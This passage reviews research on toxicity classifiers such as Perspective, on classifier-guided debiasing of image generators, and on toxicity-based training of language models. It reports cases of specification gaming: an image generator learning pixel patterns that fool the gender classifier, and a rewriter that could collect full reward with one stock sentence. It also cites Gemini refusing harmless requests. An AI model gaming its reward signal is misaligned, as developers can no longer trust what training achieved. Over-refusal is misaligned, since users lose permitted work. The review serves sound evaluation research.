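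Ordinary accuracy measures can miss this kind of bias. One common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave inflated scores to all comments about short people. The AUC was 0.93 within each group of comments, whether they were about short, tall or average-height people. When the groups were pooled, it fell to 0.79, because harmless comments about short people scored higher than many toxic comments about others. A classifier can therefore rank comments well within each group but poorly across groups.

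In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) found the same problem using a simpler test, which swaps one identity term for another. Toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

### Dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared phrases in African American English with equivalents in general American English. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, although speakers of African American English understand the second as equally harmless. "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07, and a version with a reclaimed slur scored 0.90.

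A few phrases cannot show how often this happens. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues also scored whole collections of tweets and compared the toxicity scores with an estimate of how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.45 in two collections assembled for research on abusive language, but only 0.06 in a sample of general tweets. Researchers had built one of the abuse collections by searching for words from a list of hate terms, so it over-represents the vocabulary the classifier misjudges. The small correlation in general tweets means that figures from abuse datasets overstate how much dialect influences scores in everyday text, though the error still matters for the people it affects.

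Some of the error comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text answered "yes" for 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1 per cent among workers who also saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and 30.1 per cent among those told the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have answered more cautiously because the task mentioned race. Even so, raters labelled the same words differently when they knew something about the speaker, and Perspective cannot use such information.

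These results come from versions of Perspective that no longer exist. When researchers rescored a large set of prompts in 2023, the words "black" and "white" stood out among the prompts that no longer counted as toxic, which suggests that later versions reacted less strongly to them. Perspective also fails to flag some hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which it missed implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge, and detected too little of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. A 2022 study by Gargee and colleagues, which Nogara and colleagues cite, found that putting a sentence into the passive voice could change its score significantly, even though the meaning stayed the same.

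### German and Hindi

Nogara and colleagues found a larger and more recent error. They scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2023, then had software translate the tweets into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. At the threshold of 0.7, a moderator who relied on the German scores would have removed ten times more tweets than one who relied on the English scores. Across all the thresholds they tried, the median excess was about 430 per cent.

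Translation software might lower the English scores by softening insults. To rule this out, Italian tweets were translated into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles, where abuse is unlikely, also scored higher than English ones.

The distribution of scores suggests a fault in the model. In most languages, scores spread smoothly across the scale, but more than a tenth of those for tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland took one of ten values, identical to eight decimal places. Nogara and colleagues ruled out letters such as "ä" and "ö" as the cause, because Swedish also uses them and Swedish tweets showed no such pattern. They found no particular words that explained it, and could not investigate further without access to the model.

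Comparisons between countries are clearly unreliable if the classifier scores equally toxic messages differently depending on their language. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of the QAnon conspiracy theory that used Perspective and found that German messages on Telegram were more toxic than English ones. The German messages may have been more toxic, but Perspective would have produced a difference even if they were not.

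Abuse in Hindi, by contrast, scored too low. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues found in 2021 that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. This result predates the multilingual version of Perspective that Jigsaw described in 2022, so it may no longer hold. As long as such gaps remain, a language model that produced equally abusive text in each language would look safer in Hindi than in German.

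### Retraining without notice

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Jigsaw's unannounced retraining had affected the scores of RealToxicityPrompts. The number of prompts counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 when Gehman and colleagues scored them in 2020 to 11,676 by February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49 per cent reduction, although those two figures give 46 per cent.

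Most of the largest changes were improvements. The score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 in 2020 to 0.01 in 2023. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version also relabeled 232 prompts from non-toxic to toxic, and those whose scores rose most contained crude compound swearwords that the older version had missed. The newer classifier was probably more valid, but its scores were no longer comparable with the old ones.

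Researchers still compared toxicity scores produced at different times. HELM, a benchmark suite, added language models over several months and kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for 13 of the 37 models. This changed the rank of 24 models, including some whose own scores had stayed the same. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, though its toxic share had fallen only from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Ranks were unstable where models were nearly tied, but the least toxic models hardly moved.

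New methods for reducing toxicity also looked better against their rivals than they should have. The UDDIA paper took its figures for rival methods from an older paper, which had used an older version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods with the same version, UDDIA compared less well with its rivals than it had in its own paper. Rescoring also lowered UDDIA's own expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236, although the text was unchanged and the paper was only months old.

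Rescoring only the outputs is also a problem because researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they keep the 2020 labels, the "toxic" prompts include the ones about the football club and the arthropods, which few models would continue with abusive text. The models then look safer than they would on prompts that the current version scores as toxic.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore them whenever it adds a model. If the control scores have changed, the earlier results need rescoring too. This takes little effort and works for any classifier that someone else can change. It does not make two benchmarks comparable if they use the classifier differently. HELM, for example, generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25, and used the score for the first passage Perspective identified instead of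 the score for the whole text.

### What researchers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They sorted them by hand:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
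| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

The 83 papers that used Perspective as a baseline provide mostly weak evidence about its validity. Some compared its scores with labels for a different construct, such as hate speech, so a poor result does not show that Perspective measured toxicity badly. Others used toxicity labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good agreement with those labels shows that Perspective had learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

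Another 140 papers used Perspective to measure their results, so its errors became part of the findings. Some studied toxicity, as Jigsaw intended. Others used the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually said so. The most troubling group studied hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but reported the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something different.

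A 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, measured that mismatch by comparing Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding of political incivility. F1, the standard measure here, combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Perspective scored 0.33 at its best threshold. A classifier would get that score if, for example, a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it flagged a third of all the uncivil tweets. This result undermines papers that used Perspective's score to measure incivility. It does not show that Perspective is bad at detecting rudeness, because politicians can be contemptuous in polite language.

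### The case for Perspective

The alternatives to Perspective were often worse. Hartmann and colleagues, who are severe critics, cite a 2025 test by Tonneau and colleagues on a representative day of Twitter posts. Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in that test, but it still did better than the models academic researchers had built.

Much of what critics know about Perspective comes from Jigsaw, which published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and several labelled datasets. Jigsaw itself reported the "I am a gay man" failure and later ran a public competition to reduce such errors. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced measures of bias that do not depend on a threshold, along with a large set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention. Few commercial providers have exposed their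 products to this much criticism. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this skews the record, since outsiders cannot list the faults of a closed tool.

Perspective also enabled research that would not otherwise have happened. It was free, returned scores within about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Pozzobon and colleagues add that reading highly toxic text can cause people lasting psychological harm, so using a classifier to score most of the text also reduces that risk.

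These advantages matter most when researchers compare large amounts of similar English text scored within a short period, and much less when they compare text across languages, communities or years.

### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because there is less demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with moving to another. Once the service stops, nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the scale that earlier papers used. Researchers will also be unable to run the experiments that revealed Perspective's biases, in which they change one word of a sentence, or translate it, and score it again. The cause of the German error will stay unknown unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

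They also scored 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets between May and August 2026, and released the scores with the date of each request. The archive includes German datasets, so researchers can still check whether the same few values recur. But it contains only scores from the final months of a service that changed repeatedly, so researchers cannot use it to reproduce the scores of 2020. It also has no scores for texts written later.

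Detoxify, the classifier in the browser experiment, is the most widely used open alternative and covers seven languages. Anyone can keep a copy, so researchers can name the exact version they used and others can run it again later, which solves the problem of silent changes. On the comments from Jigsaw's first public competition, its AUC was 0.986, close to the winning entry's. That figure measures agreement with labels made under Jigsaw's scheme, so switching to Detoxify keeps the disputed construct. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent, which may bias it against vulnerable minorities.

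OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free web service, as Perspective was. It scores text in thirteen fixed categories, which are more specific than a single toxicity score. Researchers who request the model under its "latest" name get whichever version OpenAI is currently running, so the rankings could shift again, as they did in HELM. OpenAI also makes some of the language models that researchers would want to test with the endpoint. Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and within what limits. Some newer classifiers take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy defines what they measure.

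Matching Perspective's accuracy is no longer difficult. For a study of 89.6 million tweets, Hanley and Durumeric trained an open classifier that predicted Jigsaw's own labels for Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments, better than Perspective did.

A project that has to switch classifiers can measure the effect on its scores by running Detoxify on the archived texts and comparing the results with Perspective's, separately for each language and type of text. The comparison would show, for instance, which Detoxify threshold flags the same share of English comments as Perspective did at 0.7. Even at that threshold, the two classifiers could flag different comments, and a threshold that matched them on comments written by people might not match them on a language model's output.

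## Aligning image generators to predicted race and gender

To align an image generator to a target distribution, developers have to turn a goal for a whole batch of pictures, such as "half of these people should be women", into an instruction for each picture. They do this with an attribute classifier that scores every face. A rule then selects which faces should change, and training adjusts the generator until the classifier's labels match the target, all without requiring anyone to look at the pictures.

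### From class probabilities to a training loss

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in this way. For gender, each round of training works as follows:

1. The generator produces 24 images from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person", and a face detector cuts out the largest face in each.
2. A classifier trained on CelebA gives each face a probability of being "male" or "female".
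3. The program draws 24 target labels at random from the target distribution, which for equal shares is like tossing a coin 24 times.
4. It matches these labels to the faces so that the probabilities would have to change as little as possible in total. Mathematicians call this kind of matching optimal transport.
5. It averages over all possible draws to find how often each face would receive each label. A face that would receive the same label at least 80 per cent of the time gets that label as its training target, and the other faces get none.
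6. The loss for each face with a target is its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. Training adjusts the generator to reduce this loss.

With two genders, the optimal matching always assigns the "female" labels to the faces with the highest female probabilities. In a batch of 24, the ten highest-ranked faces therefore get the target "female", the ten lowest get "male", and the four in the middle get no target. If the classifier labels only four of the faces "female", which is about the share Stable Diffusion produced for the rarer gender, training pushes the next six faces from "male" towards "female".

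If the classifier assigns a generated face a 0.10 probability of being female and the target is "female", the loss is 2.3. If the probability rises to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.1. The generator could achieve this by drawing a woman, or by changing the pixels in any other way that raises the classifier's score. Training finds such changes by working backwards from the classifier's output to the pixels and then to the generator's parameters. People who construct adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, use much the same calculation.

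Shen and colleagues added two penalties to limit unwanted changes. The first penalises differences between each image and the one the original generator produces from the same random starting point, and it is weakest for faces that need a different label. The second penalises faces that do not resemble any real face in CelebA or FairFace. Both use neural networks to judge resemblance, so they limit the ways of fooling the classifier but do not rule them out.

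### What the training achieved

Shen and colleagues tested the results on 50 occupations not used in training, using separately trained classifiers. The bias scores below are average gaps between group shares, so 0 means equal shares. The last column treats each combination of gender and race as a group.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Gender bias | Race bias | Combined bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
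| Tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

These are large effects. With 80 images per prompt, even a generator that drew the four racial classes with equal probability would have a race bias of about 0.06 by chance, so the score of 0.09 leaves little room for improvement. The training carried over less well to ordinary image captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." On 40 such captions, tuning for both attributes lowered gender bias from 0.60 to 0.32 but race bias only from 0.39 to 0.30.

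Tuning for one attribute can also change another. Tuning for race alone raised gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. Tuning for gender and race, with no target for age, reduced the share of people labelled "old" from 20.2 to 14.7 per cent. When the researchers added a target of 25 per cent, the share rose to 24.8 per cent.

White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces form a single class, so the target gives the three groups a combined 25 per cent. The loss would not penalise a generator for never drawing a Latino person.

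Using only two gender categories causes a similar problem. When Shen and colleagues trained on several kinds of prompt at once, the generator seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features. A batch of such faces could count as balanced if the classifier labelled half of them "female".

### Faces that mislead the classifier

Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which its image network, called a U-Net, uses to form the picture. Shen and colleagues compared tuning each part for gender. Besides bias, they measured how closely the new pictures resembled the original generator's, using CLIP and DINO, a model that compares images without using text.

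| Part tuned | Gender bias | Similarity to original (CLIP) | Similarity to original (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Image network | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

By these numbers, tuning the image network works better than tuning the text encoder, with slightly less bias and pictures that stay much closer to the originals. Shen and colleagues still recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt, because they saw that tuning the image network damaged skin texture in some faces. It also made the generator better at misleading the classifier about the gender a human viewer would see.

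The high similarity scores, which look like an advantage, fit this finding. A picture should differ noticeably from the original if training changes the man in it into a woman, but it will hardly differ if training adds a faint pattern that changes only the classifier's prediction.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the choice of component matters because tuning the text encoder changes only the instructions that the image network receives, so the network still draws people the way it learned to from ordinary pictures. They suggest that tuning the image network instead lets training manipulate low-level pixels to signal gender. This explanation is plausible, but they illustrate the problem with examples and do not report how often it occurred.

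The separate test classifiers did not detect the problem, either because the misleading faces were rare or because the test classifiers misclassified them too. Only people looking at a random sample of the faces could tell which explanation is correct.

### Rewards for under-represented labels

Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which trains the generator with rewards. Their method, Fair-GRPO, generates 20 images from a prompt, labels them and rewards the rarer labels. With two categories, the reward for a face is:

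reward = ln(number of faces with the other label / number of faces with this label)

If the classifier labels 16 faces "male" and 4 "female", each "female" face receives a reward of ln(16/4) = 1.39 and each "male" face receives −1.39. If it labels 10 of each, every reward is zero. For attributes with more than two categories, the method also subtracts the average reward across categories. A separate penalty keeps the generator close to its original version.

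Unlike Shen and colleagues' method, this training does not backpropagate through the classifier, so it cannot calculate which pixels would change a label. It can still reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If one of the four faces classified as "female" looks male to people, it also receives the reward of 1.39, and the generator becomes more likely to produce similar faces.

Chen and colleagues use the same classifiers, called SpaFreq, for both the reward and the fairness score, as an appendix to their paper confirms. This makes the evaluation circular, although they call the score external. The test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts, so the result shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but not that people would agree with the classifiers' labels.

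In an earlier test on 518 hand-labelled images, SpaFreq identified gender correctly in 97.9 per cent and race in 92.3 per cent. But those images came from eight generators that had not undergone Fair-GRPO training, so they could not include any faces that a generator learned to produce through that training.

The overall score also doesn't show that gender balance worsened for some words. Chen and colleagues report gender balance for nine loaded words as entropy scores, which convert to approximate shares of images. After training, the rarer gender's share rose from 0.5 to 9 per cent for "an aggressive person", but fell from 27 to 21 per cent for "professional" and from 8 to 5.5 per cent for "successful".

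### Training on one evaluator and testing on three

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. Its method, MultiMaxPO, rewards a set of images for including a clear example of each category. It takes the highest score in the set for each category and adds up these maxima. An image's credit for a category is the amount by which the maximum would fall if that image were removed. If five images score 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for "Black", the first receives 0.50 and the others receive nothing.

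This rule gives more reward for increasing the share of a rare category than that of a common one. If a category makes up a share q of the output, the probability that a set of k images includes it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With k = 5, raising a share from 2 to 3 per cent increases this probability by 4.5 percentage points, while raising one from 60 to 61 per cent increases it by 0.1 points. When every image belongs to exactly one category, equal shares maximise the expected reward.

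The training scores came from CLIP, which compared each image with captions such as "a photo of a Black person". Onoda and colleagues then tested the generator on 200 occupations with CLIP and two evaluators that had supplied none of the training rewards, FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions about each image. The scores below cover five racial categories and range from 0, when every image falls into one category, to 1, when all five have equal shares.

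| Generator and training | CLIP (used in training) | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| With a reward based on label counts | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| With MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.331 | 0.117 | 0.387 |
| With MultiMaxPO | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.581 |

On Stable Diffusion, the score rose by 0.24 under CLIP, 0.36 under Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 under FairFace. The gain was smallest under CLIP, whereas it should have been largest there if the generator had mainly learned to exploit CLIP. The FairFace gain means that the proportion of images that would need relabelling to reach equal shares fell from about 40 to 18 per cent. The reward based on label counts, which follows the design of Fair-GRPO, produced much smaller gains, but these also held up under the other evaluators.

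The held-out evaluators were also useful for deciding how far to optimise. As Onoda and colleagues increased the set size k, all three scores rose steeply until k reached 5. Beyond that, the CLIP score kept rising while the other two levelled off. A researcher using only CLIP would have chosen a larger set and reported a further improvement that did not appear in the other two scores.

These evaluators are not fully independent of the training. Onoda and colleagues chose the CLIP captions by testing them on photographs with FairFace labels, so the reward and the FairFace evaluator both reflect the judgements of FairFace's annotators. CLIP also labelled 212 of 500 White faces in a validation set "Latino", so a generator could raise its Latino share, as measured by CLIP, by drawing more White people. The FairFace evaluator could detect some of these errors, but it is also unreliable on Latino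 faces.

The evaluators disagreed most about the groups that human viewers also find hard to tell apart. All three evaluators agreed on 53 to 80 per cent of the images that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, depending on the category and the version of the generator, but on only 14 to 26 per cent of those it labelled Indian or Latino. When Onoda and colleagues counted only the images on which all three agreed, the score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695. This is good evidence that the mix of faces really changed, but the shares for Indian and Latino people remain uncertain.

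The scores also pool images from all 200 occupations, so they can be balanced even if every judge is White and every nurse is Asian. A generator that drew the five categories with equal probability would include all of them in 86 per cent of batches of 16. MultiMaxPO included all five in 19 per cent of batches, compared with 9 per cent for the original generator. The effect was also weaker when the prompt was reworded to "a professional headshot of a" followed by the occupation, with the FairFace score rising only from 0.332 to 0.448. Onoda and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

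### An exact match to the labels

Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and select from its output. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, prove that selection can match a target distribution exactly. To return 50 images, their basic algorithm first draws 50 categories at random from the target. It then generates and labels images until it has enough in each category, and returns a random selection with the required labels. Developers don't need to know the generator's own group shares, as long as it sometimes produces every category in the target.

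The algorithm must generate many images to find one from a rare category, and it cannot match the target if the generator never produces a category it needs. Jiang and colleagues asked the generator HiDream-O1-Image for 1,000 headshots of "a person working in medicine or healthcare", and their annotator, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, labelled all of them as young women. The researchers therefore named a category in each prompt, and 97.4 per cent of the images then received the requested label. With such prompts, a version of the algorithm with a limit of 500 images came very close to the target. It generated between three and five images for each one it returned, depending on the generator.

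The match is exact only for the labels GPT-5.5 assigned. It had to put each headshot in one of the target's 16 categories, which combined two genders, two ages and four races. It could not answer "none of these" or "unclear", so an androgynous face counted as a man or a woman, and a Middle Eastern face as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

Selecting images by their predicted labels can concentrate the annotator's mistakes, although it cannot train the generator to exploit them. Suppose one image in 500 shows an older Hispanic man, and the annotator recognises all of these but also gives the label to one in 100 other images. Only about a sixth of the images with that label would then be correct. A set in which exactly one image in 16 had the label would match the target according to the annotator, but most of the labelled images would not show older Hispanic men. Naming the category in the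 prompt reduces this risk by making real examples more common.

Jiang and colleagues propose a correction for such errors. They describe the annotator with a matrix C, whose entries give the probability that an image with a given label belongs to each category. The user then selects images to match adjusted label shares u, chosen so that Cu = q, where q is the desired shares. Suppose that 99 per cent of images labelled "female" and 10 per cent of those labelled "male" show women. For 50 per cent of the selected images to show women, the share u labelled "female" must satisfy 0.99u + 0.10(1 − u) = 0.50, which gives about 45 per cent.

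Selecting images by label cannot achieve every target distribution. If only 40 per cent of the images labelled as older Hispanic men were correct, and the share of older Hispanic men was even lower under every other label, no selection by label could return a set in which half the people were older Hispanic men. The method then aims for the closest distribution it can achieve. The user also has to know C, which depends on both the annotator and how often the generator draws each group, so changing the prompt can make the correction wrong.

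Balanced labels also don't show whether faces vary within a group. Jiang and colleagues ran face recognition software on pairs of generated headshots. For HiDream, the software classified 94.7 per cent of pairs from the same category as the same person, compared with 0.5 per cent of pairs from different categories. For FLUX.2-dev, the same-category figure was 3.7 per cent. HiDream could therefore fill all 16 categories equally while producing much the same face repeatedly within each.

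### Steering without attribute labels

Some methods avoid training on demographic labels. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) describes each category in a sentence, such as "a photo of an old person", and compares it with a neutral one, such as "a photo of a person". A model trained on captioned images converts both sentences to lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists gives a direction in which images look more like the description. While the generator is forming a batch of pictures, the method assigns each one to a category according to the target and nudges it in that category's direction.

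The results are competitive. The measure here is the discrepancy between the target shares and the shares that classifiers count, so lower is better.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

The method is "label-free" only in how it steers the generator. The meaning of "an old person" now comes from the people who wrote the image-text model's training captions, rather than from a team of annotators. The scores in the table still come from attribute classifiers, and d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that their discrepancies are only as good as those classifiers. They suggest correcting for classifier errors during generation, so that the method aims for the true share of an attribute rather than the share measured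 by the classifier.

Another label-free method, called self-debiasing, sorts a generator's outputs into clusters and balances the clusters, without naming an attribute. This avoids imposing categories from outside, but the clusters may not correspond to race, gender or anything else a user wants to balance.

Strong steering can also reduce variety in ways that group shares do not measure. In a generator of celebrity faces, steering for gender made nearly every face front-facing and centred. D'Audiffret and colleagues added a second term that favours unusual images, which restored some of the variety.

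### Error rates before and after training

Correcting group shares with accuracies measured before training works only if those accuracies still hold afterward, and training against the classifier can change them. The classifier's mistakes depend on which faces the generator produces, and training makes faces with the desired label more common, including those labeled by mistake.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women in an image generator's output before the generator is trained. After training, the classifier labels 50 of 100 faces "male" and 50 "female". Viewers see men in all 50 of the "male" faces and in ten of the "female" ones, so the true share of men is 60 per cent. A correction with the old accuracies would give (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.88, or about 45 per cent, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected 50 per cent.

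Classifier accuracy can also improve. A generator steered towards "female" may draw more stereotypically feminine faces, which are easier to classify. The old error rates would then be too high, and the generated women would look less varied. In either case, the remedy is to have people label a fresh sample of the trained generator's images.

A held-out evaluator can detect exploitation when its errors differ from those of the training classifier. If a faint pattern fools one network but not the other, the group shares measured with the two will differ. In the MultiMaxPO experiment, the gap that opened between CLIP and the other evaluators at large set sizes is a warning sign of such exploitation. A second classifier with the same design and training photographs would be more likely to be fooled by the same pattern and miss the exploitation.

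Held-out evaluators cannot detect errors that they share with the training classifier. If all of them were trained on labels from annotators who marked most short-haired women as "male", a generator could reach its target for men by drawing short-haired women, and every evaluator's results would show the target as met. A useful held-out evaluator therefore needs different labels as well as different parameters. For perceived attributes, the best choice is a new panel of viewers.

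An evaluator is also no longer fully held out if developers use it to make decisions. Someone who saves 50 versions of a generator during training and publishes the one with the best FairFace score has optimised for that score, if only slightly. Onoda and colleagues avoided this for their own method by reporting results from a fixed point in training, averaged over three runs.

### Choosing the target

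All of these methods can aim at unequal shares, and most of the papers leave the choice of target to the user. Jiang and colleagues explicitly take no position on which target is desirable. D'Audiffret and colleagues say the same of their method and point out that it can set a group's share to zero as well as to one half. Nearly all the experiments use equal shares.

Equal shares may sound neutral, but they depend on the list of categories. Here is what "equal" means for race in four of the papers:

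| Paper | Categories | Target for each |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | White, Middle Eastern and Latino together; Black; Asian; Indian | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | White; Black; Asian; Indian; Middle Eastern and Latino together | 20% |
| Onoda and colleagues | White; Black; Asian; Indian; Latino | 20% |
| Jiang and colleagues | White; Black; Asian; Hispanic or Latino | 25% |

The target for Latino people is 25 per cent in one paper and 20 per cent in another. In the other two, they share a target with other groups. Indian people have their own target in three of the four papers. Shen and colleagues merged categories partly because classifiers confused them, as did Chen and colleagues. Merging them made the labels more accurate, but it also changed how often the trained generator should depict each group.

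The best argument for equal shares is that every group should have the same chance of being depicted when the prompt gives no reason to prefer one. This argument is stronger for a request for a single picture of an unspecified doctor than for a request for 100 pictures to illustrate a report on the medical workforce. A single picture implies nothing about the make-up of the workforce, but if 30 per cent of a country's doctors were women, a set of 100 pictures with 50 per cent women would mislead readers.

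Population shares avoid that false impression, but someone has to choose the population. The world, the user's country and the profession can give very different targets. Matching the profession reproduces any exclusion that shaped it. If 3 per cent of pilots were women, a user who asked for ten pictures of pilots would see no women about three times in four. Such small targets are also hard to verify, since labelling errors alone could produce a measured share of 3 per cent.

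Other prompts leave little or no room for a demographic target. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after users shared pictures it had made of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases that clearly should not show a range. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

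A metric based on equal shares would have counted those soldiers as a success. Even a perfectly accurate race classifier would not have changed that result, because the mistake was applying the target to that prompt. Onoda and colleagues therefore apply their equal target only to prompts that do not specify appearance, such as those naming an occupation, and exclude prompts whose context implies a particular group.

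Fine-tuning can cause smaller problems of the same kind. When Shen and colleagues tried their tuned generator on prompts written for other purposes, it still drew women when asked for a woman, but it seemed to have become worse at depicting the rapper Snoop Dogg. This is one researcher's impression from a few images. A developer could test for the problem properly by adding named people and historical scenes to the test prompts and asking viewers whether each picture matches its prompt.

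## Training language models against toxicity scores

Developers can use toxicity scores to filter a language model's training data, steer the model as it generates text, reward it during fine-tuning, and grade the result. The same classifier error has different effects at each stage. If the classifier labels a harmless text as toxic during filtering, the model never learns from that text. During grading, the same error only makes the model look more toxic than it is.

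### Filtering, steering and rewarding

Developers filter training data by scoring every document and discarding those above a threshold. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did this with Perspective on C4, a large collection of web text. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85 per cent of the documents, 0.1 kept 57 per cent, and 0.05 kept 22 per cent. Only 0.6 per cent of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so more than 99 per cent of the documents that the strictest filter discarded had Perspective scores below 0.5.

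Steering leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how it chooses words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combined these probabilities with those of two other models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on online comments that no human rater had called toxic, and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half the raters had called toxic. Each token then gets a weight:

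weight = P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

P is the original model's probability for the token, P⁺ the expert's and P⁻ the anti-expert's. α sets the strength of the steering and was 2 in the main experiments. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights back into probabilities.

Suppose a sentence begins "My neighbour is", and the original model gives "kind", "gay" and an insult a probability of 0.04 each. If the expert gives "kind" a probability of 0.04 and the anti-expert gives it 0.02, the word's weight is 0.04 × (0.04/0.02)² = 0.16. If the expert gives the insult 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.05, the insult's weight is 0.04 × (0.01/0.05)² = 0.0016, a hundredth as much. But Dixon and colleagues found that "gay" is more common in toxic comments than in other comments in Jigsaw's data. If the expert gives "gay" 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.02, the word's weight is 0.04 × (0.01/0.02)²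 = 0.01, and the steered model is 16 times as likely to write "kind" as "gay".

Toxicity scores can also serve as rewards. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* used one minus the Perspective score as a reward, and had a second language model, GPT-3.5, mark the toxic passages so that training could penalise the words responsible. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trained a model to rewrite toxic sentences, using a reward that combined a classifier's non-toxic probability with a measure of similarity to the original. Without the similarity term, the model could get the full reward by replacing every toxic sentence with the same harmless one.

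### How the threshold affects the grade

Most papers evaluate the trained model on RealToxicityPrompts with two metrics from Gehman and colleagues. Both use the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of these highest scores, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose highest score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

Suppose the highest toxicity scores for ten prompts are 0.12, 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.91. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.50. The toxicity probability is also 0.50 at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it is 0.70 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.20 at 0.7. If a new training method lowers the 0.52 to 0.48 and the 0.55 to 0.49, the toxicity probability at 0.5 falls from 0.50 to 0.30, but the expected maximum falls by only 0.01. A paper that reported only the toxicity probability could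 present a trivial change as a large improvement.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, which uses 1,000 of the same prompts with five continuations each. Its main toxicity metric is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that Perspective classifies as toxic. If the risk is the same for every prompt, a model with a 48 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 (its toxicity probability) has only a 12 per cent chance in five, and a toxic fraction of 2.6 per cent.

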